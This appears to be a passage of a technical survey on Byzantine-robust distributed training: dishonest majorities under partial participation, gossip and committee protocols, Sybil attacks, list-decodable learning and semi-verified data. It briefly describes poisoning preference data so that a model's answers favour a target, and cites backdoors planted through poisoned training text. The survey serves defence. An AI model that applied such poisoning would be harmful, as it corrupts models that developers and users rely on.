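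In practice the vote resisted a much larger attack. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preferences to make the models' answers favour a particular target, such as a company. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% against the vote of 20. The certificate does not guarantee this protection, because with so many altered preferences, almost certainly every part contained some.

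## How can a mostly honest system still face a dishonest majority?

The guarantees so far depend on whose reports the server combines in one round, not on who belongs to the whole system. In a large system the server usually hears from only some contributors at a time, and most of those can be dishonest by chance.

Suppose 20% of contributors are dishonest and the server draws ten contributors independently each round. At least five of the ten are dishonest with probability 3.3%. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Larger draws are much safer, but a long run can still go wrong:

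| Contributors drawn | At least half dishonest in one round | At least once in 100 rounds | At least once in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 96% | almost certain |
| 20 | 0.26% | 23% | almost certain |
| 30 | 0.023% | 2.3% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 2.1% |

Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, attribute the risk to variation in the dishonest share from draw to draw. The standard deviation of that share in a draw of k contributors is about √(δ(1 − δ)/k). With δ = 20%, this is 12.6 percentage points for ten contributors and 5.7 for fifty. However, a smaller draw is not always riskier. A draw of one is at least half dishonest with probability 20%, compared with 36% for a draw of two.

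An unsafe round does not always do harm, but a majority that controls the median can move the parameters anywhere in one step.

The risk grows if dishonest contributors take part more often than honest ones. Suppose honest contributors are phones that are available a quarter of the time, while the dishonest 20% are always available. On average, the available honest phones then make up 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of all contributors, the same share as the dishonest ones, so half of a typical round is dishonest. Attackers can gain a larger share of a round by skipping busy rounds and appearing together in quiet ones.

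### How many contributors to draw

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how large a random draw must be to keep an honest majority in every round. For T rounds and an acceptable failure probability ε, their condition is equivalent to drawing at least

2 · ln(4T/ε) / ln(1/(4δ(1 − δ))) + 2

contributors, with the fraction rounded up. For 500 rounds and a 1% failure probability, this is 26 contributors if 10% are dishonest, 57 if 20% are, and 601 if 40% are. The number of rounds matters little: going from 500 to 1,500 raises the first figure from 26 to 29. The size of the whole system does not appear in the formula, so 601 would also be enough for a system of a million.

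A small draw still weakens the guarantee. With 150 contributors, 15 of them dishonest, the server can draw 26, but its aggregation rule must then tolerate 11 dishonest contributors. By the universal limit f/(n − 2f), the robustness coefficient κ is at least 2.75, compared with at least 0.125 if all 150 take part. A larger draw returns the error floor to the same order as under full participation. For 1,000 contributors, 200 of them dishonest, drawing about 190 per round is enough.

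In an experiment on handwritten characters with 150 contributors, 30 of them dishonest, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 contributors per round. The formula gives a minimum of 57, which is cautious here by less than a factor of two.

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) instead limits what a dishonest majority can do in one round. In most rounds, contributors report only how much their gradient has changed since the last update. If the loss is smooth and the parameters have just moved a distance s, an honest gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of s. The method therefore scales down any reported change that is larger than a set multiple of s. This limits the damage even if the server draws only one contributor and that contributor is dishonest.

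At random intervals, the method refreshes its estimate with full gradients from a larger group. Allouah and colleagues object that the analysis relies on everyone taking part in these refresh rounds, and that the error floor in its bound rises as the rounds become rarer. If one round in 1,000 is a refresh round, the floor is 1,000 times as high as it would be if every round were one.

### Delayed momentum aggregation

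Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, keep the absent contributors in the count. The server stores one vector for each of the n contributors. In each round it draws each contributor with probability p and updates the stored vectors as follows:

- if drawn: new vector = (1 − αp) · old vector + α · new gradient
- if not drawn: new vector = (1 − αp) · old vector

Here α sets the weight of new gradients. The server then applies a robust aggregation rule to all n vectors. If 20% of contributors are dishonest, they supply 20% of the vectors, even in a round when every contributor drawn is dishonest.

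Each vector follows ordinary momentum when averaged over the random draws. Momentum is the running average that protects against accumulating small shifts. A simpler design that left absent contributors' vectors unchanged would behave the same on average, but its random variation would have an extra part that grows with the length of the stored vector.

The convergence theorem assumes a smooth loss, sampling noise of bounded variance, and honest gradients that satisfy the (G, B) condition from the section on differences among contributors. Everyone must take part in the first round. The dishonest share must be below one half and also satisfy

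δ < 1 / (60c · (B² + α(1 − p)))

where c measures the quality of the aggregation rule. The error floor is then of order δG², as with full participation, and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/p.

The condition on δ is strict. Otsuka and colleagues suggest c = 10 as typical. With this value and B = 0, α = 1 and p = 0.1, the theorem covers dishonest shares only up to 1/540, or about 0.2%. Longer runs can use a smaller α, which raises this limit, but only if B is zero or small. For B² = 2, the limit never exceeds 1/1,200, whereas the general impossibility result would allow shares up to a quarter.

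Otsuka and colleagues ran experiments far outside the conditions covered by the theorem. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 25 contributors, five of them dishonest, and p = 0.1, so an average round drew 2.5 contributors. By the formula from Maric and Abbas, at least half the participants are dishonest in about a fifth of the rounds in which anyone takes part. Two standard methods, which applied a robust rule only to the contributors drawn, collapsed during the first pass through the data. A momentum version of Malinovsky and colleagues' method, which has no convergence proof, remained stable in most tests but was less accurate. Delayed momentum aggregation had the highest final accuracy in most of the tests, which covered five attacks and included contributors with similar data and with differing data.

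The method did badly with some other aggregation rules, and Otsuka and colleagues have not yet tested an attack designed against stored vectors. Memory is another obstacle, because a model with a billion parameters and a million contributors would require storing 10¹⁵ numbers. The method also needs a fixed list of contributors, which the Agora run lacked because machines kept joining and leaving.

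### When the dishonest contributors keep changing

Stored vectors and momentum help only if a contributor's past behavior is evidence of its present behavior. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that convergence is impossible if the dishonest group can change in every round. But that proof assumes a fixed amount of noise in each honest report, and a contributor can reduce the noise by averaging several gradients within one round.

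Doing this directly is expensive. A run of T rounds would need on the order of T gradients per contributor in every round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* gets nearly the same benefit from about log₂ T gradients per round on average, or 13 for a run of 10,000 rounds. In each round the server tosses a coin until it shows heads and counts the tosses, J. Each contributor computes 2ᴶ gradients. The server applies its aggregation rule to single gradients (giving A₀), to averages of half the gradients (A₋), and to averages of all of them (A₊). It then updates the model with

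A₀ + 2ᴶ · (A₊ − A₋)

and leaves out the second term if 2ᴶ exceeds T. A given J occurs with probability 1/2ᴶ, which cancels the factor 2ᴶ. Averaged over J, the differences therefore add up to what the rule would return if each contributor had averaged about T gradients.

The method uses no reports from earlier rounds, so it is unaffected if different contributors are dishonest in each round. A change in the middle of a round is harder to handle, because some of a contributor's gradients may then be honest and others false. The server drops the second term when it is implausibly large, and the method then keeps its usual rate of convergence with up to about √T such rounds, ignoring constants, or on the order of 100 in a run of 10,000. The proof requires an honest majority at every moment, shared data, and a firm limit on the noise in every gradient.

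In an experiment with handwritten digits, eight of the 17 contributors were dishonest at any one time, and the dishonest group changed at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99, which averages over roughly 100 rounds, failed when the group changed every 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, momentum still worked when the group changed every 20 rounds. The new method's accuracy stayed stable even when the group changed every five rounds.

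Outside information also removes the need for an honest majority. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) allows any set of contributors to be dishonest in any round, as long as at least one is honest and a trusted server can score every update with its own loss function.

### Learning without a trusted server

If contributors exchange reports directly, an honest majority may not be enough. Suppose there are n peers, f of them dishonest, on a network that can delay messages without limit. A peer cannot wait for more than n − f reports, because the dishonest peers may never send theirs. But the missing reports may be from honest peers with slow connections, in which case all f dishonest reports are among those that arrived. For most of the reports that arrived to be honest, n − f must exceed 2f, so f must be less than n/3. With 100 peers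 and 33 dishonest, a peer may have to act on 67 reports, 34 of them honest and 33 dishonest.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* that n ≥ 3f + 1 is the best possible condition in this setting. Because each peer has its own copy of the model, a dishonest peer can also send different vectors to different peers, driving their models apart until a gradient computed on one is useless for another. The peers therefore have to bring their vectors close together while keeping the average near the original honest average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this task averaging agreement and proved that it is equivalent to learning together, meaning that a method for either one yields a method for the other with the same accuracy.

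They give two solutions. The first requires n ≥ 6f + 1 and comes close to the best possible accuracy when nearly all peers are honest. In tests, it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when peers had similar data and almost 3 when they did not. The second requires only n ≥ 3f + 1 because it uses a broadcast protocol that stops a peer from sending different messages to different recipients, but it slowed training more than tenfold.

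The one-third limit does not apply when peers use unforgeable signatures and messages arrive within a known time. Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement is then possible with any number of traitors. Peers can therefore all obtain the same list of reports and apply the same aggregation rule to it, so a simple honest majority is again enough.

### The shape of the network

In many peer-to-peer systems, each peer communicates with only a few others. In the usual protocol, called gossip, each peer repeatedly moves its parameters a little towards its neighbours'. Whether this is safe depends on where the dishonest peers are as well as how many there are.

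Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, express the limit through two numbers. One is b, the largest number of dishonest neighbours that any honest peer has, if all links count equally. The other is the algebraic connectivity μ of the network that remains when the dishonest peers are removed. It is an eigenvalue of a matrix describing the links, and it is small when a few cuts would split the network. No method can guarantee robustness on every network with given values of b and μ unless

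2b < μ

If all peers are linked, μ equals the number of honest peers, so the condition becomes 2f < n − f, or f < n/3 again. With 100 honest peers, this allows 49 dishonest ones. If the same 100 honest peers form a ring, μ is only 0.004, and one dishonest neighbour breaks the guarantee. Information travels around the ring so slowly that a small distortion at each step outweighs it.

Gaucher and colleagues also propose a practical rule in which each peer robustly combines the differences between its parameters and its neighbours'. The rule's proof requires 4b to be at most μ, which in a fully linked network means at most a fifth of the peers are dishonest.

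### Small committees in very large systems

All-to-all communication becomes impractical with thousands of peers. Large systems can instead give the work to small random committees, but a committee may have a dishonest majority even when most peers are honest.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) arranges the peers in a tree of committees whose size grows only with the logarithm of n. The committees find an approximate median for each coordinate by counting how many peers have a value at or below some number, then repeating the count with a higher or lower number, halving the range each time. Within each committee, a cryptographic protocol computes the count without revealing anyone's answer. The protocol is secure as long as less than a third of the committee is dishonest. The dishonest share of the whole system must be below a quarter, which leaves some room for a committee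 to get more than its share of dishonest peers by chance.

If 10% of peers are dishonest, a standard bound on random sampling puts the probability that a random committee of 100 is at least a third dishonest below two in a billion. A million peers can therefore be safely divided into 10,000 such committees. Committees must be larger when the overall dishonest share is closer to a third. For the same assurance, each needs about 400 members if 20% of peers are dishonest and almost 1,200 if 25% are.

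Touat and colleagues tested the protocol with up to a million participants. The heaviest communication load on any one peer was nearly 1,000 times lower than with the closest alternative. The security proof assumes the attacker chooses which peers to corrupt before the protocol starts. An attacker who could wait until the committees were known would need to take over only a third of one committee, perhaps a few dozen machines out of a million.

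### One attacker with many identities

All these thresholds are based on the number of identities, and an identity may cost almost nothing. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many contributors. If a system has 1,000 honest contributors and registration is free, an attacker needs only 1,000 accounts to control half of the total. Liu, Shan and colleagues give this risk as their reason for studying learning with a dishonest majority in *LiD-FL*.

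*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is to stop one party from posing as many participants without an authority that vouches for identities. A system can ask each identity to prove that it has some resource, for example by solving a puzzle that needs a whole computer. But a party with 50 times the minimum resources can pass as 50 participants. If the system does not test all identities at the same moment, one computer can pass the test repeatedly under any number of names.

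The peer-to-peer theorems assume that this problem is already solved. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suppose that honest peers can authenticate the source of every message, and Touat and colleagues rely on an infrastructure that issues cryptographic keys. These keys stop an attacker from impersonating an existing peer, but someone still has to decide who receives one.

### Counting people, stake or computing power

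A system can make a dishonest majority harder to obtain by counting something scarcer than accounts and weighting each contributor by how much of it they hold. The earlier proofs still apply, because a contributor with weight 3 is equivalent to three contributors who send the same report. The proofs now require dishonest contributors to hold less than half of the total weight.

**Verified people or organisations.** *Learning from History* suggests registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. This suits a group of hospitals, which can check that each member exists. An attacker then has to recruit, bribe or impersonate as many members as there are honest ones. But the system is less open, because someone must control the register, and a run such as Covenant-72B was meant to avoid a list of approved members.

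**Stake.** Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain on which participants pay to register an identity. Validators score the contributors, and each validator's scores are weighted by the tokens, or stake, behind it. An attacker gains nothing by splitting a stake among many accounts, and the network does not need to know anyone's name. But a few holders may own most of the tokens, so a small minority of people can hold a majority of the stake. Weighting validators by stake also does not create an honest majority among the contributors. An average of only 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B, so 25 extra identities would have outnumbered them. The run had to rely on its checks on the updates and its reward system to protect against that.

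**Computing power.** A network could weight contributors by the computation they perform, so that an attacker would need as much hardware as all the honest participants combined. A well-funded attacker could match the Agora run, where most of the 330 machines had consumer graphics cards. Matching a run that trains a model of 72 billion parameters would cost more, because it takes far more expensive equipment. The network must also verify that contributors did the work, because inventing a false gradient takes almost no computation.

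These measures determine how much an attacker must spend to control a majority of contributors. They don't show that any contributor is honest, so an attacker with enough money can still gain a majority.

### One flaw in many machines

An attacker can also gain a majority by taking over honest contributors, without adding any identities. Many probability calculations assume these takeovers are independent, but contributors often run the same software and so may share vulnerabilities.

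Suppose each of 1,000 contributors has a 3% chance of being compromised in a given year. If these compromises are independent, the chance that half the contributors are compromised is negligible. Now suppose 600 of them run the same program, and the only risk is a 5% chance that an attacker exploits a flaw in it. The expected number of compromised contributors is still 30, but there is a 5% chance that 60% of the system becomes dishonest at once.

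Registration, stake and computing power offer little protection here, because an attacker who takes over the victims' machines also gains their identities, tokens and hardware. Delayed momentum aggregation does not help either, since a dishonest majority can replace its own stored vectors. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* notes that a software update can introduce or fix a security flaw, so large groups may become dishonest or honest at the same time. Keeping every program, supplier and shared data source below half of the total weight would prevent any single failure from producing a dishonest majority.

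### How large is the dishonest share in practice?

Many experiments in this field make 20% or more of the contributors dishonest. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that this is unrealistic for large commercial systems and that the plausible share is no more than about 0.1%. Even that would mean controlling a million phones in a system with a billion. They found that simple defences, such as limiting the length of each update, largely protected overall accuracy at such shares.

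If they are right, unlucky draws are no longer a concern, because with a dishonest share of 0.1%, a random draw of ten has about a one in four trillion chance of being at least half dishonest.

The estimate assumes that attackers must compromise real devices. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) accepted that this would be too expensive at scale and studied fake participants instead. Their attack substantially reduced accuracy in experiments, even against standard robust rules and limits on the length of updates. The number of fake participants an attacker can add depends on how the system admits participants and has little to do with the number of real phones.

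There is little direct evidence about what share of contributors are dishonest. *FedGuard* (2025) states that more than 90% of registered accounts on certain mobile operating systems may already be compromised, citing a 2019 study. But an account is not a device taking part in training, so this figure does not establish that any learning system has a dishonest majority.

Open training runs differ most from the systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues had in mind, because they have tens or hundreds of participants instead of millions and admit strangers by design. One attacker's few dozen machines could be a large share of the participants, so the 0.1% estimate does not apply.

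Even where the estimate holds, it applies only to attacks on a model's overall accuracy. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments required poisoning a far smaller share of the training text.

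## What can be learned when honest contributors are the minority?

When most contributors are dishonest, no method that relies on the reports alone can guarantee a single accurate answer. Some methods can still guarantee a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate.

Suppose 30 of 100 contributors are honest and all report 0. The other 70 can form two more groups of 30, one reporting 100 and the other 200, with ten contributors to spare. The server receives reports from three groups of equal size, any of which could be the honest one. If it returns only two answers, at least one of the three values is 50 or more away from both. Otherwise two of the values would be less than 50 from the same answer, and so less than 100 apart. The attackers can replace 100 and 200 with z and 2z, for any z, so no list of two answers has a bounded error.

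If the honest share is α, the n reports can contain ⌊1/α⌋ separate groups of αn reports. The list therefore needs at least ⌊1/α⌋ entries, which is 3 for an honest share of 30%, 10 for 10% and 100 for 1%. When more than half the contributors are honest, only one such group fits, so a single answer can be enough.

If honest contributors are known to agree exactly, a list of ⌊1/α⌋ entries is also enough. The server lists every value that at least 30 of the 100 contributors sent, and there can be at most three such values.

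### List-decodable learning

*A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2008) introduced this kind of guarantee for a problem with no dishonest contributors. Suppose a program must sort documents about baseball, football, theoretical computer science and AI into three groups. It could merge the two sports or the two computing subjects, and the similarities between documents may fit both answers equally well. The program can return both groupings and let an expert or a further test pick the better one. The term "list-decodable" comes from error-correcting codes, where a decoder may return several possible messages if there is too much noise to identify one.

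In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) extended the idea to mostly false data. They call a problem (m, ε) list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be within ε of the truth. Their method makes no assumptions about the dishonest data, which may depend on the honest data.

### Why a short list is enough

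Honest reports usually differ, so the server cannot simply count identical values. Charikar and colleagues give a slow but simple argument that a short list still works. The following version uses 1,000 contributors, 300 of them honest, and assumes that the honest reports have a variance of at most σ² in every direction:

1. Look for a group of 300 reports whose variance is at most σ² in every direction.
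2. Keep the group if it shares at most 45 reports with each group already kept.
3. Repeat until no other group qualifies, then list the average of each group.

The server can keep at most four groups of 300 reports. Five groups would form ten pairs, each sharing at most 45 reports, so together they would contain at least 5 × 300 − 10 × 45 = 1,050 different reports, more than there are in total.

The honest group's variance is small enough to qualify. If the server did not keep this group, it must share more than 45 reports with a group the server kept. In any group of 300 with a variance of at most σ², the average of any 45 or more members is within 2.4σ of the group's average. The shared reports belong to both groups, so the two groups' averages are at most 4.8σ apart. One of the four or fewer answers is therefore within 4.8σ of the honest average.

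Dishonest contributors can send reports similar to the honest ones and make up most of a group, but the group's small variance keeps its average near the honest reports that remain. If they instead send very different reports, they can only form groups of their own, which add wrong answers to the list without removing the good one.

For any honest share α, the server allows an overlap of ½α²n reports. The list then has at most 2/α entries, and one of them is within 2σ√(2/α) of the honest average.

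This procedure is far too slow to use, because there are more than 10²⁶⁰ ways to choose 300 reports out of 1,000.

### An efficient algorithm

Charikar and colleagues' main result for averages is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of reports and parameters. It returns a list of order 1/α, and with high probability one entry is within a distance of order

σ · √(log(2/α) / α)

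of the true mean. If at least 51% of the reports are honest, one entry is enough.

The algorithm treats each report as a small training problem with its own loss:

1. It gives every report its own copy of the parameters and fits each copy to its report, with a penalty that keeps all the copies inside a small ellipse. Dishonest reports can affect the honest copies only by changing the shape of the ellipse.
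2. For each report, it checks whether an average of many other copies would fit nearly as well. An honest report should pass, because many others resemble it. If a report fits only its own copy, the algorithm reduces its weight.
3. It repeats these steps until the ellipse is small. Honest reports can lose some weight, but together they keep at least half of it.
4. It divides the copies into clusters and runs the procedure again on each cluster, halving the search radius each time.
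5. It lists the centre of each final cluster that contains nearly αn copies.

The list is short because the final clusters do not overlap. With an honest share of 30%, the algorithm can be set to return at most three entries, the smallest number possible.

The same theorem covers other training problems if each report's loss is bowl-shaped. For losses that are only convex, the guarantee can be too weak to use. Charikar and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, whose excess loss they bound at order 1/√α, but a classifier that gives even odds on every input has a loss of only 0.69.

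The theorem also requires at least d/α reports for d parameters, where α is the honest share. For a million parameters and an honest share of 10%, that is 10 million reports. The method therefore has the same practical limits as the filters for an honest majority.

Later work made these methods faster. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) aims for a running time close to that of principal component analysis, the standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. In *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) gave a simpler technique and used it to build the first efficient method that takes advantage of the mean having only a few nonzero entries.

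### How small the error can be

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, worked out the smallest error that any list can guarantee. If only the variance of the honest reports is bounded, it is of order σ/√α. If the reports follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in every direction, it is of order σ√(log(1/α)). The table omits constants and gives the errors as multiples of σ:

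| Honest share (α) | Fewest entries | Error with bounded variance | Error with Gaussian reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 2.1 |

An example shows why a longer list does not help much when only the variance is bounded. Suppose the honest share is 10%, σ is 1, and every entry of every report is either 0 or 3.33. In each coordinate, a tenth of the reports have 3.33, independently of the other coordinates, so the variance is 1 in every direction.

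For any coordinate, the tenth of the reports that have 3.33 there could be the honest group, because their variance is at most 1 in every direction. Their average is 3.33 in that coordinate and 0.33 in all the others. Each coordinate gives a different possible honest group, and the averages of any two are 4.24 apart. With a million parameters there are a million such groups, so any list with fewer than a million entries must miss at least one of their averages by 2.12 or more.

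This trick fails if the honest reports are Gaussian, because their entries would not take only two values. But a server that checks only variances cannot use this difference. Suppose 1% of the reports are honest, with a variance of 1, and the rest are bunched tightly at a point 10 away from the honest average. Along the line between the two groups, the overall variance is 1, the same as for honest reports alone, but the average of all the reports is 9.9 from the honest average.

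The gap shows up in higher powers of the distance from the overall mean. In this example, the average fourth power along that line is about 100, compared with 3 for Gaussian reports with a variance of 1. The algorithm from Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore looks for unusual values of polynomials. With polynomials of degree j, its error is of order α^(−1/(2j)), apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on j. For an honest share of 1%, this is 10 for degree 1 and 3.2 for degree 2. The amount of computation rises quickly with the degree, since the algorithm works with matrices that have about dʲ rows, or a million rows for 1,000 parameters and degree 2.

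The algorithm also needs a new way to remove outliers. An ordinary filter discards reports far from the median, which works when most reports are honest. If honest reports are a minority, the values may form several clusters, and the median may lie in a dishonest one. A *multifilter* instead returns several subsets of the reports, which may overlap, and guarantees that at least one has a substantially higher honest share. The algorithm then continues with each subset.

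There is evidence that no fast method can reach the smallest possible error for Gaussian reports. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a broad class of algorithms that use the data only through estimates of averages would need either extremely precise estimates or exponentially many of them to reach that error. Other kinds of algorithm might do better.

### Longer lists with smaller errors

The limit for Gaussian reports assumes that the list length is at most some fixed power of 1/α. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked what a longer list could achieve. They proved that, when the variance is 1 in every direction, one entry can be within any chosen distance ε of the true mean if the list has

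exp(C · log²(1/α) / ε²)

entries, where C is a constant. The length does not depend on the number of parameters. They also proved that a list of this form is necessary, though with a different constant.

The proof considers every mean that an honest group could have, given the data. It selects possible means that are at least ε apart and assigns each point in space to the nearest one. Let qᵢ be the probability that an honest report lands in the region around mean i if that mean is the true one. At least a share αqᵢ of all the reports must then lie in that region. The regions do not overlap, so these shares add up to at most 1, and

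q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … ≤ 1/α

If the means are far apart, each qᵢ is at least ½, so there can be at most 2/α means. If the means are closer together, the qᵢ are smaller. The hard part of the proof is showing that the sum of the qᵢ still grows as more means are added and eventually exceeds 1/α.

Halving the error raises the list length to the fourth power. If C were 1 and a quarter of the reports were honest, an error of 1 would need about 7 entries, an error of 0.5 about 2,200, and an error of 0.1 about 10⁸³. Chen and colleagues point out that, for a fixed honest share, an error of 0.01 can be reached in time polynomial in the number of parameters. With the same values of C and the honest share, however, the list length would have more than 8,000 digits.

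The efficient version also needs a number of reports that grows exponentially with the length of the list. The result settles how accuracy and list length trade off for Gaussian data, but the method is not yet practical for small errors.

### Training several models at once

Liu and colleagues apply the list idea to model training. In their method, LiD-FL, the server keeps q models, where q is at least ⌊1/α⌋. Each round has five steps:

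1. The server picks one of the models and one of the contributors at random, and sends the model to that contributor.
2. The contributor trains the model on its own data and returns the change. A dishonest contributor returns anything it likes.
3. The server adds the changed model to the list and keeps the original, so the list now has q + 1 models.
4. Every contributor votes for one model. Honest contributors choose the one with the lowest loss on data they have set aside for testing.
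5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

If all the honest contributors vote for the same model, the others cannot remove it. Suppose 14 of 35 contributors (40%) are honest, so the server keeps two models and adds a third. The honest contributors' choice gets at least 14 votes. To remove it, the 21 dishonest contributors would have to give each of the other two models more than 14 votes, which takes at least 30 votes. In general, q + 1 models cannot all have αn votes, because that would require more than n votes in total.

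The convergence theorem assumes that every loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, that all honest data come from the same source, and that the server has a lower bound on the honest share. Honest contributors must also estimate each model's loss accurately enough. If the honest share is 40% and there are two models, each estimate must be within a set margin η at least 94.1% of the time. With enough contributors, the loss of the best model on the list approaches the lowest possible value, apart from an error floor.

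Progress is slow when few contributors are honest. A round helps the best model only if the server picks both that model and an honest contributor, which happens with probability α/q, where α is the honest share of contributors and q is the number of models. This probability is 20% when 40% of contributors are honest and there are two models, but 1% when 10% are honest and there are ten models. The bound on the error floor is proportional to q/α, so it is 20 times as high in the second case for the same noise and margin η.

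Liu and colleagues tested the method with 35 contributors, 60% of them dishonest. On handwritten characters from 62 classes, the table shows the lowest accuracy across six attacks:

| Method | Simple classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2% | 1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2% | 1% |
| Geometric median | 2% | 1% |
| Average with a limit on update length | 1% | 0% |
| LiD-FL | 55% | 71% |

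Some rivals did better than LiD-FL when the dishonest contributors sent random noise. Under this attack, the neural network reached 78% accuracy with a limit on the length of updates, 71% with LiD-FL, 33% with the plain average and 19% with the geometric median. With the simple classifier, all four rivals did slightly better than LiD-FL against the noise. On small photographs, LiD-FL exceeded 50% accuracy against the other five attacks, while every rival stayed below 30%.

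These figures overstate the accuracy a user without test data would get. Liu and colleagues tested every model on the final list and reported the best accuracy, whereas each rival method returned a single model. All contributors in the experiments also had data from the same source. If honest contributors held different kinds of data, they might prefer different models and split their votes, in which case the guarantee against removal would no longer hold. Liu and colleagues leave such data, and a proof for neural networks, to future work.

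### Choosing from the list

The list is guaranteed to contain a good answer, but the server still can't tell which one it is. If the list has about 1/α entries and only one is good, a random choice is right with probability about α. No rule based on the same reports can reliably do better. When three groups of reports are equally plausible, the probabilities of choosing each group's answer add up to at most 1, so at least one group's answer is chosen with probability at most a third. If that group is the honest one, the server will usually choose wrongly.

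Picking one contributor at random and trusting its report also succeeds with probability α, but the good entry on the list is more accurate because it combines information from the honest contributors, even though nobody can identify them. With a million parameters and a variance of 1 in each, a single honest report is typically 1,000 from the true mean. With enough reports and an honest share of 10%, the good entry's distance from the true mean is at most a small multiple of 3.2.

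In some settings, the recipient can choose among the models. A hospital can test each model on its own patients, as the honest contributors do in LiD-FL, and keep the one that works best. Different hospitals may choose different models.

The other entries on the list can also be useful, because some may describe other honest groups. Suppose a developer collects ratings from several honest groups with different preferences. Any group that makes up at least a fraction α of contributors could count as the honest group in the theorem, so the list must contain an answer close to each such group's average. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* makes the same point about data that fall into several clusters. Charikar and colleagues show that the groups can be told apart if their averages differ by more than about σ/√α, even when some of the data are false. An attacker can still create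 a false group close to a real one, so the server may have to split the real group in two or combine it with the false one.

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to choose one model from the list. If the list has three reward models and all three prefer answer A to answer B, the good one must prefer A too. But attackers who control a share of at least α can add a model that disagrees with the good one on any question they like. They can therefore block a unanimous decision, though they cannot force a wrong unanimous decision on a question where the good model is accurate.

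All these uses require an estimate of the honest share that is not too high. If the server assumes that 30% of contributors are honest and only 20% are, the list may leave out the honest group because it is too small. If the server assumed 10%, the list would include the group but would need at least ten entries. To pick one of them reliably, the server needs information from outside the reports, such as a small sample of verified data.

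## What can restore a single answer without an honest majority?

Suppose again that five contributors report 0 and five report 100, but the server also has one report from a source it trusts. If the trusted report is 3, and honest reports rarely differ by more than 10, the contributors who reported 0 are almost certainly the honest ones. The server can use the trusted report to choose between the two groups even if that report is too inaccurate to serve as the answer.

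Outside help can also come from checks on the contributors' calculations, or from payments that make lying costly. Each kind of help replaces the assumption of an honest majority with another.

### Choosing from a list with verified data

Charikar and colleagues call the first case the semi-verified model. The server receives the same kind of data as in list-decodable learning, with an honest share of α, plus v verified points guaranteed to come from the target distribution. The model fits large crowdsourced datasets, where someone can often check a few items carefully but not all of them.

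One use for the verified points is to pick an answer from the list that list-decodable learning produces. To compare two candidates, the server averages the verified points and measures the average's position along the line between the candidates. The nearer candidate wins. Suppose the points are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, one candidate is exactly right, and a wrong one is a distance D away. The wrong one then wins with probability at most exp(−D²v/8). With m candidates, all the wrong ones at least D away, the chance that any of them beats the right one is at most

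(m − 1) · exp(−D²v/8)

This probability grows in proportion to the number of candidates, m, and shrinks by a fixed factor with each verified point, so the number of verified points, v, only has to grow with log m. If D is 4, four verified points are enough to choose among 10 candidates with 99% reliability, five among 100, and six among 1,000. The number of parameters does not matter, because each comparison takes place along a single line. If the server instead used the average of four verified points as its answer, that answer would typically be 500 from the true mean in a model with a million parameters.

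Usually the best candidate is only within some distance ε of the truth. The server can then measure how far each candidate is from the farthest rival that beats it, and choose the candidate for which this distance is smallest. If the verified average is accurate to within ε along every line through the best candidate, that candidate loses only to rivals within 4ε of it. The chosen candidate is therefore also within 4ε of the best one, and so within 5ε of the truth. This needs on the order of log(m)/ε² verified points.

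Chen and colleagues obtain a guarantee of this kind for Gaussian data in their work on longer, more accurate lists. With their list length, the number of verified points needed is on the order of log²(1/α)/ε⁴, compared with d/ε² for averaging verified points alone, where α is the honest share, ε is the error and d is the number of parameters. For an honest share of a quarter and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the contributors' data reduce the need for verified points only if the model has more than about 200 parameters. However, the list algorithm is not yet practical for errors this small.

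These calculations assume that attackers do not know the verified points. If they did, they could place a false group where the chance errors in those points favour it.

### Using verified data in a few directions

Liu and colleagues (the team behind *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, not LiD-FL) combine the two sources directly, without a list. Their method has three steps:

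1. The server filters out suspicious reports until fewer than p directions have an unusually large variance.
2. In the directions with the largest variance, where lies may have shifted the average a long way, it uses the gradient from its own verified data.
3. In all other directions, it uses the average of the remaining reports.

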